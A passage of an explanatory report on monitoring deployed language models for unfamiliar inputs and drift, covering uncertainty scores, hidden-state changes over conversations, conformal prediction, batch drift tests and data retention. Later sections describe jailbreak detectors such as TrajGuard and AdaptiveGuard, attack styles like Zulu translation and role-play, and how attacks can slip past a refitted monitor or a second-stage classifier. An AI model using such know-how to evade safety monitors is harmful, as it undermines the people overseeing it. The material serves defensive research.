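Measures of the model's uncertainty don't solve the problem, because almost any added document makes the model look more certain. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested this on factual questions in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. One of their measures estimates the number of different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral 7B, it averaged 4.18 without a document and 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant one. The irrelevant documents made the answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

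Soudani and colleagues propose adjusting the uncertainty score, U, according to whether the documents support the answer. With the weights for their best version, the adjusted score is

$$U_{\text{adjusted}}=(1.2-0.05E-0.05R_1-0.9R_2)\,U$$

The model answers once without the documents and once with them. E measures how far the two answers agree, R₁ how well the documents support the first answer, and R₂ how well they support the second. Each runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0.2 if the answers agree and the documents fully support them, and 1.2 if the answers differ and the documents support neither. For Llama 2 on PopQA, the adjustment raised one uncertainty measure's AUROC, which reflects how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.638 to 0.725.

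The adjustment requires a second answer and a separate fact-checking model, and it assumes that the documents are correct. An error in the kiln manual would make a wrong answer look well supported. Support from the documents is still the relevant property here, so a label on such an answer should report it separately from distance from the training data.

### Hidden states move during a conversation

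*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, tests whether patterns in a model's hidden states keep their meaning as a conversation continues. The researchers used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and looked for a direction, here a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, that separates true answers from false ones.

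They wrote generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question with each possible answer and recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find a weighted sum of the hidden state's values that was high for true answers and low for false ones.

When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers, the result reversed, and false answers to held-out questions scored as more factual than true ones. The direction might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the data and refitted the direction so that it had to identify true answers in both settings. They used this more robust direction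 for the main experiments.

They summarized each set of questions with a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the score along the direction, a⁺ is the true answer to question q and a⁻ is the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, because the false answer now scores higher than the true one.

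The researchers replayed two existing conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. For generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. The model's answers changed too, as these accuracies show:

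| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Text framed as a story changed the scores far less than the conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun had very little effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the hidden states adapt to the role the model is playing, which doesn't require any lasting change in what it knows.

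The scores reversed less strongly in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version. The opposite-day prompt also reversed the scores in Qwen3 14B, but that model was too inaccurate on the harder questions for the researchers to test the rest. The researchers used only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic, and did not establish what causes the movement.

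These experiments tested directions for concepts such as factuality, not distance scores, so what follows about distance is an inference. If a conversation moves the hidden states for a question, their distance from a fixed centre will usually change too, but it may stay the same. For example, if an answer moves along one direction from 1.5 standard deviations on one side of the centre to 1.5 on the other, its contribution to the squared distance is 2.25 both times, so a distance score could miss the reversal. Because generic questions were stable, a developer who checks a live score with general-knowledge questions could find it steady while the scores for the conversation's actual topic were changing.

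*Drift No More?* (2025) compares the predictions of a test model and a reference model at each turn, given the same conversation history. The difference between them did not keep growing as the conversation continued. Correcting only for turn number would therefore be too crude, because the content of the conversation also affects how far a model moves.

### Comparing conversations with similar conversations

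A developer can replace the short reference questions with real conversations, grouped by length, turn number and whether they contain documents or tool results. Five length bands, four turn bands, a yes or no for documents and a yes or no for tool results make 80 groups. With hidden states of 8,192 numbers, the 80 covariance matrices would take up 21 GB. Each group would also need more than 8,192 conversations, or over 655,000 across all groups, unless the developer adjusted the matrices.

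It takes much less data to keep one mean and covariance and set a separate cut-off for each group. With 1,000 conversations per group, about ten would exceed a 1% cut-off, which is enough for a rough estimate. Separate cut-offs would restore the intended false positive rate for each kind of conversation. They wouldn't make a strange request easier to detect, because the request would still barely move the average.

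Matching reference inputs by length isn't enough if their format differs. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to show whether a model's hidden states distinguish a test from ordinary use. The test prompts and casual prompts had the same distribution of lengths, but the probes still reached nearly 100% accuracy by relying on format. A distance score could likewise reflect the layout of a price table instead of its content. Matched references would also go out of date as users, tasks and model versions change, and collecting them means storing private conversations.

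The current conversation can be the reference set. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) fits a boundary around the hidden states of turns that belong to a conversation and flags turns outside it. Its preliminary results were promising, but the method detects a change of subject rather than distance from the training data. In the kiln conversation, it would flag a simple question about the weather but not a tenth question about florvanes.

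### Scoring the new message separately

Running the new message through the model without its context recreates the conditions of the original test, so the wire question gets the same score on turn 1 and turn 31. For a model with 70 billion parameters, processing 50 extra tokens takes about 7 trillion operations, roughly 0.05% of the computation needed to process the 100,000-token context once.

This works only if the message makes sense alone. "And for the other one?" is a short, ordinary question even when "the other one" is an obscure kiln. The service could first have a model rewrite the message as a complete question, but that adds a delay, and the model may get the user's meaning wrong.

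A second score can use the message's hidden states or token probabilities within the full context, averaged over only the message's 50 tokens to avoid the dilution. The difference between the two scores shows what the context contributed. For "florvane", surprise falls from 23.3 bits to 1.7, so the conversation supplied about 21.5 bits of information that the model did not have from training. A label could describe the term as unfamiliar to the model but explained in the conversation, although this wouldn't show whether the explanation was correct.

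A score for the whole context can still show that the documents or tool results are unlike anything in the reference set. Scoring each document separately would help catch one strange page that could otherwise be missed among many ordinary ones. But the developer would then need a cut-off for each kind of score, and a user would have to interpret several results.

### Following the score as the answer is written

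A streaming score updates with each token and gives recent text more weight. Suppose 100,000 tokens score 0 and the next eight score 10. The average over all the tokens is 0.0008, while the average over the last eight is 10.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a streaming score to detect answers to requests that try to get around a model's safety rules. It has one reference region fitted to 8,000 harmless instructions and another fitted to 10,000 harmful ones. For each token of the answer, it subtracts the token's squared Mahalanobis distance to the harmful region from the same distance to the harmless region. It averages the results over the last eight tokens and over eight layers, then smooths them over time. If the score stays above a cut-off for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model checks the text. If the check finds nothing harmful, the score resets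 and generation continues.

The distance score depended heavily on this second check. The system added false alarms on 1.0% of harmless test requests with the check and 18.4% without it. In that test, the distance calculations added 0.8 milliseconds to an answer of up to 128 tokens, and the full system added 190 milliseconds. In another comparison, the full system added 5.2 milliseconds per token, or 2.6 seconds for a 500-token answer.

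TrajGuard reduces dilution in the answer, but its reference regions are fixed and come from separate instructions, so its score could still be affected as the hidden states move during a long conversation. Liu and colleagues say that specialized subjects such as medicine or law may require new reference data and periodic recalibration. Like relative Mahalanobis distance, TrajGuard can also give an unremarkable score to text that lies far from both regions.

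The same approach can work from turn to turn. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies standard change-detection methods to measures of reasoning quality at each turn, to see whether they give early warning of a failure. One such method, CUSUM, keeps a running total. At each turn it adds the new value minus a fixed allowance, and it resets the total to zero if it would fall below zero. Suppose a distance score, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, takes the values 0.2, −0.3, 1.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3 over six turns. With an allowance of 0.5, the totals are 0, 0, 0.6, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.7. The total would pass an alarm level of 2 on the sixth turn, although no single value was unusually high. Lowering the level to 1 would give a warning two turns earlier but cause more false alarms.

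### Weighting the calibration data by closeness

A developer can keep the same score but change how to convert it into a statement about errors. Conformal prediction does this by giving a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer takes questions with known answers, calculates the probability the model gave each correct answer, and sets a cut-off that about 90% of those correct answers meet. For a new question, the set includes every answer that meets the cut-off. The 90% rate holds if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones.

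Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to new kinds of questions. They convert old and new prompts into embeddings and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then give more weight to old questions that the classifier scores as similar to the new ones. They also add one imaginary question that no cut-off can satisfy, with a weight equal to the largest real weight, which makes the result more cautious.

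Suppose a developer has 80 old questions about physics and 20 about electrical work, but users now ask mostly about electrical work. At some cut-off, the answer sets leave out the correct answer for four physics questions and five electrical ones. Ordinary conformal prediction counts these nine failures plus the imaginary question, which is 10 out of 101, or just under 10%, so it accepts the cut-off. If each physics question instead has a weight of 0.25 and each electrical question a weight of 4, the failures weigh 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 4 = 21. The imaginary question adds 4, which brings the failures to 25 out of a total weight of 104, or 24%. The weighted method therefore loosens the cut-off and includes more answers.

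The weighting also leaves less usable evidence. The effective number of calibration questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where wᵢ is the weight of question i. In this example it is 100²/325, so the 100 questions count as only about 31.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 17 groups of MMLU questions, calibrating on one group and testing on another in all 272 combinations. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the 90% target in more than half of the combinations. The weighted method came closer in most cases where the ordinary one fell short, but its answer sets were moderately larger. All the questions were multiple choice with six options, and free-form answers would need a different way to measure errors and set size.

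The method needs a batch of new prompts, but not their correct answers, to calculate the weights. It then uses one cut-off for the whole batch. A live service could regularly update the weights using recent prompts, but Lin and colleagues say this would need new theory.

The measure of closeness also has to account for whatever affects the error rate. Gemma's accuracy on the same questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0% after a conversation. If the embedding covers only the question, the method gives the same weights before and after the conversation and misses this drop. If it covers the whole conversation, the question may again be averaged out.

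## What can be done by scoring in batches afterwards?

A live score has to be ready within seconds and can use only what has happened so far. In batch scoring, a developer stores the answers and scores many of them together, that night or at the end of the week. This leaves time for slower measures, such as searching the whole training set, generating five more answers to each question, or running a nearest-neighbour search over billions of segments like LMD3's. The developer also has the finished conversation. If the person who asked about wire gauge later wrote that the cable was getting hot, that message is better evidence of a bad answer than any distance from the training data. Scoring a thousand inputs together can also show a change that is too small to see in one.

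The user has usually acted on the answer before a batch score arrives. If someone asks the wire question at 10 a.m. and a scoring job starts at midnight and takes up to 24 hours, a warning arrives 14 to 38 hours after the answer, when the cable may already be behind a finished wall.

### Scoring the day's answers overnight

In the simplest design, the developer scores each stored answer and acts on the highest scores. The developer could notify the user, pass the conversation to a reviewer, or add documents on a poorly covered subject to the service's retrieval collection.

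Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell delayed processing at half price. *Batch Mode in the Gemini API* (Loher and Dharmadhikari, 2025) announced Google's version in July 2025, which returns results within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Batch API* has the same discount and time limit and accepts up to 50,000 requests per batch. Anthropic's *Batch processing* accepts up to 100,000 requests or 256 MB per batch, and most batches finish within an hour. A developer could therefore shorten the wait by submitting a batch every hour instead of every night.

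A service that gives a million answers a day could have a second model read 2,000 tokens of each conversation and write a 100-token assessment. At Anthropic's batch prices, this would cost about $125 a day with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and $10,000 with Claude Fable 5.2. Reading one conversation of just under 100,000 tokens, like the one about the pottery studio, would cost half a cent with Haiku and 40 cents with Fable.

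These services return text or embeddings, so a developer who wants Mahalanobis distance on hidden states still has to run the model directly. Saving one averaged hidden state of 8,192 numbers per answer takes 33 GB for a million answers. Saving every token's hidden state at one layer would take about 16 TB if the answers average 500 tokens. The developer can instead save only the text and run it through the same version of the model later.

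### Has this week's traffic changed?

A developer can also ask whether this week's inputs, taken as a group, differ from the reference set. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Suppose a distance score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference set, and this week's inputs average 0.1. For one input, a shift of 0.1 is nearly useless, with an AUROC of about 0.53. But the average of 1,000 independent inputs varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so the shift is

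$$z=\frac{0.1}{1/\sqrt{1000}}\approx 3.2$$

standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would turn up about once in 600 tests.

The calculation assumes the reference mean is known exactly. If the mean is estimated from another 1,000 texts, z falls to 2.2. Correlation between messages can lower z even more. If the 1,000 messages come from 100 people who sent ten each, and the correlation between one person's scores is 0.5, they carry as much information as about 180 independent messages, and z is 1.3. A developer should therefore sample one message per user, or at least count users instead of messages.

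Testing whether the average is too low, as well as too high, also reduces the danger of a reversed ranking. In the earlier ten-coordinate example, unfamiliar inputs had an average squared distance of 8 instead of 10. Over 1,000 inputs, that average would be about 14 standard errors too low, which is as clear a sign of change as an average equally far above 10.

An average score still misses some changes. If some inputs move closer to the centre and others move away, the average may stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets of embeddings directly. Like LMD3, it uses a kernel, k, to score how close two texts are:

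$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Here the x are the n reference texts and the y are this week's m texts. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If pairs of reference texts average 0.60, pairs of new texts 0.62 and pairs with one text from each set 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. If the mixed pairs averaged 0.61, the result would be 0.

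To judge whether 0.12 is large, the developer pools all the texts, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. If only four random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is 5/1,000. The work grows with the number of pairs, from about 2 million for two sets of 1,000 texts to 20 billion for two sets of 100,000.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell the reference texts from the new ones, as described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). The developer labels the two sets 0 and 1, shuffles them together, trains on one part and measures accuracy on the rest. If the sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50%. With 1,000 held-out texts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 60% accuracy is more than six standard errors above 50%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried this on research papers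 from different fields of machine learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, the classifier told the fields apart in every trial, and when both sets came from the same field, the test reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials.

The classifier can find a difference that nobody thought to measure, and a reviewer can see what is new by reading the texts it is most confident about. However, it is less sensitive to small changes. If the 0.1 shift were the only change, even the best possible classifier would be right just 52% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 1,000 held-out texts and a 5% false alarm rate would detect that shift only about 35% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,900 held-out texts.

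New kinds of input usually make up a small part of the traffic, which makes detection harder still. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered photographs and handwritten digits in many ways and tested whether various methods noticed. The best one compared the outputs of an image classifier on the two sets. It detected these shares of the alterations:

| Share of inputs altered | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
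|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When only a tenth of the inputs had changed, the test often failed to detect the change, even with 10,000 inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that scoring inputs individually may work better in such cases.

Repeating a test every week makes a false alarm more likely over time. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, and at a 0.1% rate it is 5%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats the scores as a continuous stream and looks for the point where their behaviour changes, as CUSUM does within a conversation.

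### Is the change harmful?

A two-sample test can show that inputs are different, but that is weak evidence that the answers are worse. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on another. The test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, warns that a model can also get worse while its inputs look the same. Only two of the sources it reviewed monitored changes in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs.

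Finding out whether a change is harmful requires grading some of the inputs. Rabanser and colleagues graded only those that the classifier was most confident were new, which were between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of all inputs. If the model does badly on those, the change is probably harmful.

A second model can do most of the grading if people check some of its work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines the model's grades with the human ones. Suppose a grading model marks 6% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People check 200 of the 10,000 answers and find 16 errors, six of which the model missed. The model underestimates the error rate by about 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9%, give or take 2.4 points. The 200 human grades alone would give 8%, give or take 3.8 points. In a test that gradually introduced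 questions too hard for the monitored model, combining the grades triggered the alarm significantly sooner.

The best evidence on real users comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2026), *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o judged whether these models' answers were better or worse than those of a model fine-tuned on requests like the test ones.

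Each comparison was between a reference set of 1,000 fine-tuning requests and a set of 1,000 test requests. MAUVE, the similarity measure in the table, runs from 0 to 1 and compares how often embeddings from the two sets fall into the same clusters. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

| Difference between fine-tuning and test requests | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to matched model | Beat matched model |
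|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

As the time gap lengthened, similarity fell and losses rose, which supports using drift as a warning. But the size of the shift predicted losses poorly across the three rows. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, yet models lost about twice as often across user groups. One probable reason is that the two models compared across time shared much of their training data, since the matched model's data included the earlier months. Even so, a similarity of 0.6 does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm. Perplexity hardly distinguished these shifts from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already made most of the requests predictable.

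### New users, new tasks and new model versions

The mix of requests changes over time for ordinary reasons. In Seegmiller and Preum's examples, later requests tended to be longer, with more instructions about format, and heavy users often reused templates. Length alone might therefore raise a distance score from month to month, so the weekly comparison needs the same length matching as the original test.

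The service changes as well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that new model versions, edited prompt templates and updated document collections can all change behaviour without any change to the host application's code. A new model version matters most for a score based on hidden states, because the new hidden states are not comparable with the old ones. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the standard deviations were 2 and 0.5, and the point (2, 0) had a distance of 1. If a retrained model puts the same text at (0, 2), its distance under the old statistics is 4, although neither the text nor the reference set has changed.

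When a new version replaces the model, the developer has to run the reference texts through it, refit the mean and covariance, and set a new cut-off. This takes little computing, since 40,000 questions of 50 tokens come to 2 million tokens, the same as 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens. Updating the error rates is harder, because the new model will make different mistakes and someone has to grade its answers. Embeddings from a separate model avoid the refitting, but their distances would not change even if the new version had learned a subject that the old one lacked.

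A developer can find out why scores have shifted by scoring the same few hundred stored questions every week. If the scores for these questions shift, the model or the scorer has changed, but if only the live scores shift, the change is in the users or their documents.

### When updating makes harmful inputs look normal

Regularly refitting a reference set on recent traffic keeps it current, but can also hide a slow change. Suppose the average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the developer compares each week's 1,000 inputs with the previous week's. The difference is only 0.45 standard errors, so the test will rarely detect it. After 20 weeks, the shift from the original reference is more than 12 standard errors. A developer who updates the reference should therefore keep an unchanged copy and test against both.

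Harmful inputs can also enter the reference set. If the cut-off is the score that 1% of the reference texts exceed, only that 1% can be flagged. Suppose a new kind of attack makes up 5% of the traffic used for refitting. Even if the attacks have the highest scores, the new cut-off can flag at most a fifth of them. If they make up 10% of the traffic, it can flag at most a tenth.

Changed behaviour can also go unnoticed when it makes up only a small share of the data, because the measured change is then hard to distinguish from noise. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) studies panels of language models that vote on answers, and periodically refits its estimates of each model's errors. When a tenth of the refitting data contained changed behaviour, the measured change was 0.036, barely above the 0.033 expected from noise. When a fifth did, the measured change was 0.074.

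In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard model that updates itself. They worked with Transurban, a toll road company whose customer service assistant uses a language model. The guard is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 6,905 harmless and 12,233 harmful short prompts, which also served as the reference set. For each new prompt, the guard averages the hidden states of the second-to-last layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of two centres, one harmless and one harmful. It flags a prompt that lies farther away than 99% of the training prompts.

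The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the cut-off was meant to flag 1%. The ten kinds of attack included text in code, Zulu translations and role-play. The guard had already been trained on 17,176 other attack prompts to separate attacks from ordinary text, so attacks in general were not new to it.

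After flagging a prompt, the guard trains on it by adjusting a small set of added parameters. It typically needed two updates to reach its best result on a new kind of attack. When Yang and colleagues updated one guard on all ten kinds in turn, it recognized every held-out example of each kind after training on that kind. Its performance on ordinary prompts barely changed.

Every prompt used for these updates was a known attack, which would not be true in live use. If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, the same rates give 955 correct flags and about 35,000 false ones, so 97% of the updates would come from ordinary prompts. Treating all of them as attacks would teach the guard to block harmless requests that merely look unusual, such as Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations, while treating unusual prompts as harmless by default would teach it to accept new attacks. A person or a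 better model therefore has to decide which flagged prompts are attacks before the guard learns from them.

Yang and colleagues also tested the detector only before the updates. Each update changes the guard's hidden states, so the stored centres and covariance fit those states less and less well, as they would after a new model version.

### A map of topics prepared in advance

Some of the slow work can be done before a question arrives. A developer could sort past questions into topics, then record how much training text covers each topic and how often the model answers questions on it incorrectly. When a new question comes in, the system would only need to identify its topic and look up those figures.

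Anthropic already groups conversations in a similar way to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that converts a short description of each conversation into an embedding, groups similar conversations, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy from broad categories, such as writing assistance, to specific ones. To produce a distance label, a developer would add a coverage figure and an error rate to each group.

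The lookup takes very little time. With 10,000 topics and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the list of topic centres takes up 41 MB, and comparing a question with all of them takes about 20 million operations, far fewer than creating the question's embedding. The main expense is grading 100 answers per topic, or a million in total. This would cost about $10,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 at the token counts used earlier, and the developer would have to repeat the grading for each new model version. If ten of a topic's 100 answers are wrong, its estimated error rate is 10%, give or take 6 percentage points.

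Rare topics will have fewer graded answers, and those are the ones a distance label is for. A developer can combine their results with those of the broader category:

$$\text{estimated error rate}=\frac{\text{errors}+k\,p}{n+k}$$

Here n is the number of graded answers on the topic, p is the category's error rate, and k is the number of answers that the category's rate counts for. Suppose the model got six of 20 questions about kiln wiring wrong, and its error rate for home electrical work in general is 10%. The raw rate of 30% is uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. With k = 50, the estimate is (6 + 5)/70, or 16%.

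The map needs to separate tasks as well as subjects, since describing Lyme disease is much easier than diagnosing it. It also needs a distance limit, so that the label gives no error rate when a question lies too far from its nearest centre. Without that limit, a question about a kiln released last month would get the kiln topic's error rate, even if the training data didn't include that kiln's manual.

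### Who may keep the conversations?

All these designs require the developer to keep something from private conversations. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from its developer services for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which excludes their content from those logs. The embedding service is eligible for zero retention, but the batch service isn't. A customer that requires zero retention could therefore create an embedding during the conversation and store it, but couldn't send the conversation to OpenAI for overnight batch scoring.

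Providers have recently pushed for more retention because some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as one reason the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days since June 2026, including on platforms where customers previously had zero retention. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and the system logs every access. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some organizations can temporarily use Claude Fable without retention while Anthropic rolls out an option to keep the monitoring data in storage the customer controls.

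OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews another arrangement, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations while the data stays in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI staff receive only the type and severity of a problem. Both companies built these systems to find misuse, but the same arrangement could return distance scores without showing anyone the text.

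Deleting text after 30 days makes refitting harder. Refitting for a new model version requires the original texts, because nobody can convert the old hidden states into the new model's. Unless users have agreed to longer storage, the developer needs a permanent reference set from another source, such as volunteers or public collections. The developer can keep averages and counts of past scores, so comparisons with last year remain possible until the model changes.

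If nobody is allowed to read the inputs, a developer can compare facts about them instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) introduces ProxyDrift, which stores details such as the length of each query and the labels a language model gives it inside the protected system. A two-sample test on those details can show that users have started asking longer questions or different kinds of question, but it can't detect changes that the chosen labels don't cover.

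Summaries of groups can leak private information too. In Clio, one model removes personal details from the descriptions, the system drops small groups, and another model checks the final summaries. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data, extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Outside testers who audited Clio for Anthropic couldn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider attackers who can add conversations. This has mattered more since August 2026, when Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio. A topic map that showed users only an error rate would reveal much less than a written summary.

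### Combining a live score with a delayed one

A live score can choose which answers get a slower check. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and 10% are wrong. A live score with an AUROC of 0.6, as in the earlier example, flags 10% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. The slower check generates five further answers, has an AUROC of 0.75 and flags 5% of the right answers it receives. If both scores follow bell curves of equal width and make their mistakes independently, the numbers are:

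| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the live score | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Flagged again by the slower check | 4,500 | 4,400 |

About half of the 8,900 notices would be correct, compared with one in six of the live flags. The service would generate 540,000 extra answers, which at half price would add about 27% to the day's generation costs. Checking every answer would require 5 million extra answers and add 250%. If the service picked the same number of answers to check at random, the slower check would catch about 2,650 wrong ones, so using the live score to pick them catches about two-thirds more.

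But more than 95% of the wrong answers would get no notice, mostly because the live score never flagged them. The developer should also send a random 1% of the unflagged answers to the slower check or to human graders. In this example, that sample would contain about 8,900 answers, about 820 of them wrong. Grading them would show how many wrong answers the live score misses and on which topics it misses the most, and the developer could add the results to the topic map.

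Checking for unsafe prompts can use the same two-stage structure, but it has a different weakness. Yang and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per prompt for their small guard and 1.1 seconds for Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. Llama Guard would therefore need 306 hours to check a million prompts. If it checked only the 36,000 or so that the small guard flags as unusual, the two together would need about 14 hours. But in Yang and colleagues' preliminary test of three unfamiliar kinds of attack, Llama Guard detected only 50%, 20% and 12% of them. As a second stage, it would reject most of the small guard's correct warnings about such attacks, so a developer has to test the slower check on unfamiliar inputs too.
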